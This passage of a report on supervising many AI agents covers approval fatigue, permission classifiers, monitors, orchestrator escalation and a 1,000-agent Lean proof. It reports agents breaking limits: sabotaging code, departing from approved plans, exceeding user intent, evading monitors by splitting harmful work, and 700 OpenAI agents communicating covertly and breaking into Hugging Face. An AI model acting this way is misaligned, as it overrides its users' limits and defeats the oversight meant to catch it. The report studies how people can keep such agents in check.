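Varying the agents' roles is easier. When Begin and colleagues gave ten agents on one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with the roles and 70.4% without them, a difference well within the margin of error.

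Some checks don't need a second opinion. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a supervisor can see this without knowing the answer. But a model that accepts only the false claim passes the test. Ordinary software can check work such as code or calculations by running tests or redoing the sums. This avoids the models' shared blind spots, as long as the tests cover the right things.

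### When a shared fault is easier to fix

Running every agent on one model also has advantages. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues mention easier maintenance and more predictable behaviour. A shared fault can also be easier to find and repair than many separate ones.

Suppose 100 agents are each processing invoices from a different supplier, and all of them read 03/04 as 4 March when it means 3 April. A supervisor who carefully checks any one agent's work on such dates will find the fault. If only one agent had it, checking one at random would find it 1% of the time. After finding the shared fault, the supervisor knows what to look for in the other 99 agents' work and can add one line about dates to the shared instructions, whereas 100 different faults would each need a separate investigation.

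This only works if somebody checks the agents' work, because no agent would stand out, and a reviewer on the same model might misread the dates the same way. The new instruction also doesn't fix invoices that agents have already processed, or reports that other agents have built on them, so the supervisor would need records of which results used the wrong dates. A bad correction would also reach all 100 agents, so it makes sense to try each correction on a few first.

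Instructions can't fix every fault. If the model can't read a certain kind of chart, telling it to read more carefully may not help, and most supervisors can't retrain it. Supervisors could instead give the agents the charts' data in another form, send those charts to a different model, or have a person check them.

### Robots that share firmware

Robot swarms can have both kinds of failure too. In the experiment on steering 40 robots, each robot misjudged its orientation by a different amount, so averaging their headings removed much of the error. If a fault in the robots' built-in software made every compass read 20 degrees too far to the right, the robots would agree on a heading that was 20 degrees off, and adding more robots would not reduce the error. An error can also spread through a swarm, as when one robot lights its rescue beacon by mistake and the others relay the signal.

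In one respect, robots with the same firmware can be more alike than AI agents with the same model. Conventional firmware usually gives the same output for the same input, while a language model generates words partly at random and may get a question right on the second try. When Begin and colleagues increased this randomness from low to moderate, the correlation between copies of Llama fell from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy fell only from 71% to 69%. Increasing the randomness further reduced the correlation to 0.21 but also lowered accuracy to 62%.

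A firmware fault may not affect every robot at once, because their surroundings differ. If the fault appears only on steep ground, the first robot to reach a slope may fail while the others are still on the flat, which gives the supervisor some warning. But a hundred AI agents that start the same job together may reach the same confusing instruction within seconds. Agents with different jobs are more like the robots, since each may reach it at a different time or never.

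Robots also develop individual faults as motors wear out and sensors get dirty. AI agents have no parts to wear out, though one may lose access to a file or fill its memory with irrelevant text. If a larger share of agents' faults comes from what they have in common, comparing agents with one another will catch fewer faults than comparing robots in a swarm does.

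## Developers supervising several coding agents at once

Much of the evidence about supervising a handful of AI agents comes from programmers. Each agent usually has its own task, and the programmer deals with the agent directly rather than through an orchestrator.

### How many sessions people run

Most of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed in June 2026 ran two to four coding sessions at a time. Their individual maximums on their own machines ranged from three to eight, though one had also sent small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. They started extra sessions mainly to have something to do while waiting for the first agent. One developer who ran five or six at once was nearly always answering questions or redirecting an agent, and said it felt like full-time coding again.

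Other sources give similar numbers. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually opens three or four sessions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises people to keep to two or three until they know their limit, because their capacity for making decisions will run out before their computing allowance does. These figures reflect habits and advice, so they don't establish how many agents one person can supervise.

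The interviewed developers had trouble keeping track of even these small numbers of agents. Agents' questions and errors needed the quickest response, but developers often missed them and later found an agent stuck. Ten of the 14 arranged their windows to keep every session in view, but they still missed updates when they turned away. One developer could not remember or find the instructions they had given an agent. Another let agents do overlapping work and spent more time reconciling the results than it would have taken to run the jobs one after another.

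### A planner, a log and a dashboard

ParallelPilot, which Long and colleagues built to help with these problems, runs alongside a developer's usual coding tools. It has three parts:

- **Planner.** The developer pastes in a list of jobs, called tickets. A language model looks for tickets that change the same file and tickets that need another ticket's result. It then proposes which agent should do what, and in which order. The developer can change the plan, and each agent works in a separate folder.
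- **Log.** This keeps a full record of each session, a medium-length account of its decisions and progress, and a one-line summary.
- **Dashboard.** Each ticket has a card under "done", "running now" or "next". The card turns yellow and blinks if the agent has asked a question, hit an error or been inactive for too long. It turns green when the agent reports that it has finished, but the ticket moves to "done" only when the developer accepts the result.

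In one example, two tickets change the same file, tickets.py, so the planner schedules them one after the other. When the developer asks whether a fourth agent would speed things up, the answer is no, because the remaining tickets would still have to wait for earlier ones.

### More tickets, but no clear gain in control

Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot in August 2026 with 16 developers from their own company. All had run parallel sessions before, but 15 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each developer worked on two small apps, one for dating and one for shopping, using ParallelPilot for one and only GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for the other. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which tools were used for each app.

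Each app came with six tickets and a limit of 20 minutes. Two of the tickets required changes to the same file, two depended on each other, and two were independent. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| | Copilot only | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
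| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Felt in control* | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents* | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Trusted the output* | 4.50 | 4.69 |

*No statistically significant difference.

Developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot than without it, and at their busiest they ran about one more agent at once. The true gain could be larger, because six of the eight people who started with ParallelPilot said they applied what they learned when they later worked without it.

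The experiment tested all three parts together, so it can't show which helped. Developers whose ratings of planning and coordination improved most also tended to gain most in tickets per minute. Those whose ratings of monitoring improved most felt more efficient but did not clearly complete more work. With only 16 people, this is weak evidence that the planner raised output more than the dashboard did.

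The tickets also didn't require developers to review code or merge changes, which is a large part of their job. Developers who finished every ticket both with and without ParallelPilot took an average of 12.4 minutes with it and 15.9 without it, a saving of 22%. If each ticket had also needed four minutes of careful review, the totals would have been 36.4 and 39.9 minutes, a saving of only 9%.

### Why awareness did not bring control

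Developers' awareness of overall progress rose by 2.6 points, but their sense of control rose by only 0.4 and their success in redirecting agents by 0.2. Something other than awareness seems to have limited their control, although a study this small could easily miss a modest gain in control.

The developer's dashboard mostly shows whether each agent is active. If an agent is building the wrong feature, its card shows "running", as it would if the feature were right. To correct the agent, the developer has to read the code, work out what is wrong and remember what the ticket required.

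The operators who helped 800 drones choose a site had an easier job in this respect, because their commands directly changed the support shown on their display. They could order a group to abandon a poor site without finding out why any drone favoured it.

ParallelPilot may also have removed some work that helped developers stay in control. Without the tool, developers had to reconstruct what each agent was doing whenever they switched sessions, and two participants said this reinforced their memory. One described using ParallelPilot as "giving up my internal representation". Another noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of asking the agents further questions.

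Long and colleagues recommend giving developers a short path from an agent's status to the code and decisions behind it. They also suggest that the amount of detail should depend on the task, since a change to a database's structure deserves a closer look than a small fix to a line of code.

### More text than a person can read

Even when the evidence is easy to reach, there may be too much of it to read. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of a word). An adult reads about 5.3 tokens per second, so an agent writes six to nine times as fast as a person can read. Three agents writing at once would produce text about 19 to 27 times as fast as one person can read it.

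Agents spend some of their time waiting for tests and other programs, so the gap is smaller over a whole day, but it is still large. One request to Claude Code typically leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, which would take more than 13 minutes to read at 238 words per minute. Checking code is slower than reading ordinary prose, and understanding how a change affects the rest of a program can take even longer.

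People therefore skim and miss things. In an experiment that Long and colleagues cite, more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that sabotaged their code, and 94% failed to detect the sabotage. When a monitor gave an explicit warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code. The most common reason for failure was that they had hardly reviewed the code.

### Four forms of oversight

Developers can avoid some of this reading by doing more before an agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four forms of oversight, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The table compares these forms with the work of the Raytheon team at Fort Campbell.

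| Form of oversight | What developers did | Nearest equivalent at Fort Campbell |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Wrote standing instructions and listed forbidden actions | Divided the town into regions to keep drones apart |
| Planning together | Revised a plan with the agent and split the work into small tasks | Prepared a mission plan and tried it in simulation, without the robots' help |
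| Watching live | Occasionally glanced at the agent's log | Followed the robots on a display and sent new orders |
| Reviewing afterwards | Read the changes and ran tests | Less to judge, since a robot had either read a tag or not |

The biggest difference is when the work happens. The commander's workload peaked during the mission, whereas developers rarely watched their agents and talked most about reviewing the results. Two developers said correcting an agent partway through was inefficient and unreliable. One had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

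Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The four categories partly reflect the interview questions, which covered work before, during and after a run. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so there was often little to watch. Agents can now work alone for hours, which makes it riskier to review only at the end, because an early mistake can affect the work that follows.

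Reviews were hard because developers hadn't written the code. They also had to review each correction, because the agent might have changed something else while making it. Some developers read every line of code that would join a larger system, but many used shortcuts. They assumed an agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed summaries, or trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can easily make the same mistake.

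### A right answer from the wrong method

Checking only an agent's final answer can miss mistakes in how the agent reached it. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a case from a biology laboratory where researchers were testing how well AI agents could do routine laboratory work. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent all of them.

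That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers found the problem only when they examined how the agent reached its answer. With another group of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong result.

Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe a system in which five agents worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents were farthest apart from west to east. To produce that short answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

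A well-chosen check can be much quicker. In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions when a fly walks. If they didn't, the agent was probably using the wrong data. But the graph could still look normal if every label was off by one video frame, so the researcher also had to know which errors it would not show.

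Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can see the relevant parts of its work, and have real control over it. Of these conditions, ParallelPilot improved visibility, at least of agents' progress, which may be why it did little to help developers redirect agents.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents stop to ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention to them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the role of approver itself encourages this. Users want the agent to finish the job, but they also have to judge whether each step is safe, which requires them to know what the agent has already done and what could go wrong. When nearly every request is routine,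 people answer out of habit and don't easily switch to careful thinking for the rare one that matters.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of agents erodes the skills people need to supervise them. They call this an "irony of automation", a term the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used in 1983 to describe how operators of automated systems lose practice and are then least prepared when the system fails. The evidence that this happens with AI agents is still limited, since much of it comes from self-reports or from other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Passi is also an author of the interview study and the laboratory study, so the three works are not fully independent.

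Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were safe, so these rates do not prove that people are careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, and is not good evidence of growing trust.

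A better test is to give people a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests, so the number of requests may not explain all of it. Most testers also approved the command early in a session, before they had much time to get tired. The study may underestimate how careful people are with their own projects, since the testers had none at risk. Anthropic also used the results to support a change to its own product.

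Many approval requests are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some cases involved both. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script.

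People may also become less critical of finished code as they review more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. They approved the code in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones, while the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. But the agents' code may have improved over the same period, or reviewers may have learned which problems were worth raising.

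None of these figures separates people who run one agent from people who run several. If attention declines with the total number of requests, a developer with three agents would reach the fiftieth request about three times as fast as a developer with one.

### Fewer requests, better chosen

One argument about approval fatigue is that people can review well if agents ask them less often and about more important things. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting agents take some actions freely within set limits, grouping related actions into one review, and having software do the checks that need no judgement. They also want organisations to give supervisors breaks, training and regular practice at doing the work themselves, because they don't think better tools are enough.

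People seem to look harder at some requests than others. Claude Code users reject only 3% of its requests for individual actions, but 39% of the plans it proposes. They may find plans easier to understand or have stronger opinions about them, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove they are better at spotting danger in plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approving a plan instead of each step as one way to reduce fatigue.

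Approving a plan helps only if the agent follows it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 accounts from Reddit posts of agents failing to do a task as users expected. In 11.5% of them, the agent had departed from an approved plan or another expected way of working. The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. People post about unusual or annoying experiences, so these figures don't show how often such failures happen.

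Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of failure, and the users considered the more severe ones harder to notice. A system that asks for help only when something looks obviously wrong could therefore miss the cases where a person's judgement would be most valuable. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a simulation in which each request made the next approval more likely. Making fewer requests helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered.

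Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automatic safety check, and actions that pass go ahead. If the check blocks an action, the agent tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking for approval. The check blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment. People had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so also having a person review every command would have raised the total to just under 90%.

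Real work is harder to judge than clearly dangerous test commands. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It often identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

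These results are good evidence for automating routine approvals, but they don't show that people review the remaining requests more carefully. Testing that would require giving two groups the same dangerous request, mixed in with many routine requests for one group and with a few important ones for the other.

Designers can also limit the damage from a careless approval. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants normally read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "always allow" just to dismiss them. The researchers tested a system in which "always allow" applies only within a specific boundary instead of giving the tool unlimited permission, so a careless click exposes less of the user's computer. An agent can still do more than the user asked while staying within its permissions, as participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had experienced.

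Supervisors could check whether they are still paying attention by occasionally planting a harmless error in an agent's work, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that measuring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance.

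### Comparison with the robotics findings

Several findings from robotics also apply to supervising coding agents. Cummings and Mitchell's drones waited longest when the operator had not noticed that they needed help, and coding agents were likewise left waiting when developers had not noticed their questions. As in OFFSET, workload seemed to depend more on the number of decisions than on the number of agents or robots. Some developers were busy with a few varied sessions, while one could send 20 small, separate jobs to the cloud. People also kept tasks small for coding agents, as they had for the robots in Olsen and Wood's maze.

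ParallelPilot's results also support the finding that a summary can improve awareness, but Long and colleagues asked people to rate their own awareness. The drone researchers tested it with questions. ParallelPilot's results give less support to the idea that better awareness leads to better control.

Robot operators often intervened too early, whereas developers rarely watched their agents and users approved almost every request. People may be more likely to correct a robot heading for a wall than code that looks plausible but is wrong. Swarm operators routinely redirect moving robots, but the 2025 interviews suggest that stopping a coding agent and starting again was sometimes better than correcting it partway through. Newer agents may respond better to corrections.

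These studies did not vary when a person intervened, so they can't show whether neglect benevolence occurs with coding agents. They also did not test outlier detection. The agents in the ParallelPilot experiment ran on the same model by default, but Long and colleagues did not measure whether they made the same mistakes.

These studies also didn't measure span of control, the number of agents one developer can supervise effectively. Researchers could measure it by giving developers similar tickets to complete with one, two, four or eight agents, allowing time for review, and then checking the finished code for faults.

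## Teams of hundreds or thousands of agents

A developer with three coding agents can skim what they write, but a team of a thousand produces far too much for that. The people in charge have to decide beforehand what they will look at and what they will leave to software. Anthropic has described in some detail how this worked in two projects in which teams of agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

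The theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long, and a version that a computer can check is much longer because it has to include every step that human readers would fill in themselves.

### One lead agent and 999 helpers

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes the larger project. A team of 1,000 agents running on an early version of that model wrote the proof in 28.7 hours. The researchers gave the team 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way), a one-sentence sketch of the route, the definitions it needed and 47 supporting results from the earlier project. The team then worked like this:

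1. One agent was the lead. The researchers told it to split the problem into parts and assign them to the other 999, and told those helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear.
2. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.
3. Each agent wrote proofs in its own copy of the project and submitted them to a shared version, where a program graded them.
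4. The software reminded the lead 19 times how much time was left and encouraged it to keep going.

No researcher steered the team during the run. The database probably saved the lead a lot of work. If each helper had asked the lead just one question an hour, a new one would have arrived every 3.6 seconds.

Other software monitored the agents. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with no internet access. An automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions afterwards. Nobody had to answer permission requests, so approval fatigue was not a problem.

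The earlier project ran in August 2026, and Anthropic published it in September.

| | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of proof | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| How agents kept track of the work | A platform built for mathematics | A general-purpose database |
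| Human direction during the run | Occasional instructions | None |

The second project was much faster, but the extra agents may not be the main reason. It also had a newer model, results from the first project and a list of milestones. Choosing good milestones is a large part of planning a proof, so people had done some of the supervisor's work before the run began.

Adding agents also strained the hardware. A single machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and the researchers had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs because it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved this.

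### What people did during the 11-day project

Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed the first project, gave the agents only occasional instructions. One, quoted by Anthropic, was "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of the code, the statement of the theorem.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). The team fixed this by switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had developed, rather than by supervising the agents more closely. The platform keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents could query it for unproved statements that were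 ready to work on.

People could also follow progress easily on the graph by counting the statements the agents had proved. The agents' forecasts were less useful. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major part would take "1–3 weeks", and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step they had expected to take weeks took just over two hours. These errors may not be typical, because Claude chose most of the published excerpts, often because they came from important moments.

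Agents usually checked that a statement was true before others tried to prove it. At about 10 am on the ninth day, they found a false statement in one branch of the proof. They corrected it and finished the branch before 1 pm. Someone who checked the project once a day could have missed both the mistake and the correction.

The reviews were not fully reliable. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement after arguing that a certain case was fine, but another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample. That evening, an agent objected to a second statement that had passed review, and that statement was also false. Reviewers that run on the same model can share blind spots, so a second reviewer may not catch what the first one misses.

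In this project, though, a missed mistake could only waste time. Agents might have built on a false statement, but nobody could have completed a valid proof of it, so the final theorem would have remained unproved. In a project without such a check, the same mistake could have ended up in the finished work.

### Why one person can accept a proof that nobody has read

The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. It applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came before it.

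This greatly reduces what a person has to check. Someone reading 5.3 tokens per second without a break would need about 12 years to read the second team's two billion tokens. (Producing them would cost about $80,000, not counting input, at the price of $40 per million output tokens given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).) But the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and a mathematician can check in a minute whether it has been written correctly.

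A supervisor who has confirmed the statement still needs to know three other things.

First, the proof must not assume anything it shouldn't. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add a new axiom. Anthropic's final check would have failed if the proof had contained a "sorry" or used any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Second, the pieces must fit together. Prove2Me checked each piece separately, assuming that the statements it relied on were true. If statement A relied on B and B relied on A, both could pass although neither was proved. The team therefore rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as a single project, where such circular reasoning would fail. Before that check, a colleague asked whether the whole theorem was now formalized. An agent replied that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". A reply like this helps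 a supervisor because it separates what software has confirmed from what it hasn't.

Third, the checker must work. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Anthropic had also run its proof through nanoda, a separate version of the kernel written in another programming language. This makes an undetected error much less likely, because two separately written checkers are less likely to have the same bug.

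### What a proof checker leaves out

How useful a checked theorem is depends on what it states. Fermat's Last Theorem is stated using only whole numbers, so the agents could not have changed its meaning by defining an advanced concept badly. But several of the intermediate results have the names of famous theorems and cover only the cases this proof needed. According to the project's documentation, these should not be cited as the general versions, so anyone who wants to reuse one has to read exactly what it states.

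The checker also did not assess how the proof was organised. When Anthropic later asked Claude to assess the 11-day proof, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word. One basic result appeared in more than 300 files. After an update to Lean and its main library, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. These problems make the proof hard to maintain, though the theorem is no less true.

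Such problems matter more in ordinary software, which people have to keep changing. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that, at the company Cognition, agents working in parallel made unstated choices about style and unusual cases that often conflicted. Yan found that teams whose agents all write at once were still little used in April 2026. The designs that worked let several agents contribute ideas but kept the writing in a single sequence.

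Most tasks have only a partial check. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines for $20,000 without active human intervention, and their compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. Building Linux is a demanding test, but a compiler that passes it could still mistranslate a different program.

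For other work, software can confirm very little. Suppose 1,000 agents search DNA databases for new enzymes and suggest 200 candidates. A program can confirm that the sequences exist and differ from known ones, but finding out what they do takes laboratory work. A laboratory that can test two candidates a week would need nearly two years to test them all. Using 10,000 agents would only make the queue longer, unless they got better at choosing candidates.

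A correct result can also come from unacceptable behaviour. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, says OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said it could not rule out that the agents had drawn on data from a human researcher close to a solution. A proof checker would not reveal this, because it examines the argument, not the source of the ideas. Supervisors therefore need records of what the agents accessed as well as a check on the result.

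### Supervision in layers

When software can't tell whether work is acceptable, someone has to judge it. In a layered system, agents send questions and results to an orchestrator, which handles most of them and passes selected ones up to a person, a step called escalation. OFFSET's dispatcher also stood between the commander and the robots, but it mainly passed orders down.

The programmer Steve Yegge runs 50 to 60 agents, organized in layers, that are building a video game. *Fences, not Sandboxes* (Yegge, 2026) describes 18 long-running "officer" agents, all on Claude Fable 5, that each head an area of the work. They direct other agents, mostly on different models, that write code, review it and monitor the system. Only five agents deal with the people involved, who number about ten and include the designers and an accountant.

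Yegge is enthusiastic about the results, but this is one person's account, and it gives no figures for how many mistakes the officers miss. The hierarchy may well help. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They have more trouble when they are long-lived equals with separate goals and nobody in charge.

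The share of decisions that an orchestrator escalates determines how much work the person has. Suppose 1,000 agents each make ten decisions a day that might need a person. Of these 10,000 decisions, 50 do need one, and each escalated decision takes the person four minutes.

| | 1% escalated | 0.1% escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that reach the person | 100 | 10 |
| Time needed each day | 6 h 40 min | 40 min |
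| Important decisions missed by a perfect orchestrator | 0 | 40 |
| Important decisions missed by one that recognises 80% of them | 10 | 40 |

At the lower rate, the supervisor has an easy day but sees only ten decisions, and so misses at least 40 of the 50 important ones, however good the orchestrator is. At the higher rate, the orchestrator's judgement matters, and the supervisor has a full day's work.

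Layers also don't guarantee that one person can supervise a larger team. With 10,000 agents and the same 1% rate, 1,000 decisions would arrive each day, enough to keep nine people busy for eight hours each. One person could cope only if the rate fell to 0.1%. This would be safe if important decisions became rarer as the team grew, perhaps because many agents shared a task and one answer applied to all of them. If the agents had unrelated jobs, there would probably be ten times as many important decisions, and the person would miss at least 400 of the 500.

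### When the orchestrator misjudges

An orchestrator's mistakes may follow a pattern. Suppose the ten missed decisions in the example all concern customers' personal data, because the orchestrator classifies such decisions as routine. It will then miss about ten every day. The supervisor has no obvious way to notice, because he or she still receives 100 sensible-looking questions each morning.

Checking a random sample of the decisions the orchestrator kept back finds the problem slowly. A sample of 100 from those 9,900 decisions has only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten, and checking it doubles the supervisor's workload. After ten days of daily samples, there is still more than a one-in-three chance that the supervisor has seen none of them.

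A fixed rule can work better. Ordinary software could send every decision about personal data to the supervisor, even if the orchestrator would not have escalated it. But if 300 decisions a day involve personal data, this adds 20 hours of work a day. A narrower rule, such as escalating only when data would leave the company, might be manageable, but somebody has to think of it in advance.

Supervisors can also test an orchestrator by planting decisions that it should escalate. If five of these involve personal data and it escalates none of the five, the supervisors learn on the first day that it misses decisions of that kind. The planted decisions need to resemble real ones, and they can reveal only the kinds of mistake that the supervisors thought to test.

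In the 1,000-agent team, the classifier and the monitor were a further safeguard because they did not rely on the lead agent to report problems. But checking each action separately can miss harm that several agents cause together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites the GTG-1002 case, in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because someone had deliberately divided harmful work among many agents. Its broader point is that a group can lack a safety property that every member has. Monitoring one agent well therefore does not show that a company can monitor a thousand.

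### Davenport's case for outlawing large swarms

Davenport, who has co-written a book about AI agents, thinks agents need a person in the loop to behave well, and that this is possible with perhaps fewer than ten agents. With more, Davenport believes, neither one person nor a group could keep track of everything the agents do, and the risk of trouble seems to grow with the size of the swarm. Davenport therefore wants to outlaw large swarms.

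Davenport does not say how large a swarm would have to be. The figure of ten is Davenport's judgement and is not based on a measurement, but it is in line with the small numbers of coding agents and robots that people manage when they deal with each one individually.

The most worrying incident in Davenport's article involved 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately in a test. They found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. This supports Davenport's concern about oversight, because supposedly unconnected agents had become a group.

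It also shows why a ban would be hard to write. OpenAI had not set these agents up as a team, so a limit on team size might not have applied to them. A limit on how many agents a company may run at once would have covered them, but also thousands of unconnected customer-service agents. Under a limit on team size, a company could also divide 1,000 agents into 100 teams of ten, each with its own supervisor, and nobody would be responsible for what happened between teams.

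The article lists several other break-ins by OpenAI agents, but doesn't compare them with the record of small teams. A company that runs more agents will have more incidents even if each agent is no more dangerous. Showing that size itself adds risk would require incident rates per agent, or per hour of work, for teams of different sizes.

Limiting each supervisor to ten agents would not let people follow everything either, because even one coding agent writes faster than its supervisor can read. A supervisor with ten agents can probably still remember what each is doing, which is an advantage, but even then depends on summaries and automatic checks for the details.

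The Fermat projects are the best evidence against an outright ban. Nobody followed each of the 1,000 agents, yet the result can be trusted. Martin concludes that such teams can achieve ambitious goals "within carefully designed safety boundaries". But Martin also calls the run a toy experiment, and Anthropic sells the model. The agents had no internet access, and their work could be checked almost perfectly. The project is therefore weak evidence about agents that send emails, spend money or write reports whose quality is a matter of opinion.

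For that kind of work, supporters of large teams rely on AI supervisors. Yegge goes furthest and expects laws to govern AI systems, replacing programs that try to contain them. Davenport cites a Google DeepMind paper that also predicts agents will monitor one another, but describes how they would do so as an important unsolved problem. Davenport concludes that people must do the monitoring. That does not follow if there is too much for people to monitor, though the lack of a solution is a good reason to keep agents away from work where a missed problem would do serious damage.

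Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. It also warns that existing institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough.

Rules based on what agents can access and whether anyone can check their results would address these dangers more directly than a limit on the number of agents. A limit of ten would have prevented 1,000 agents without internet access from proving a theorem, but it would allow five agents to run a bank's payment system.
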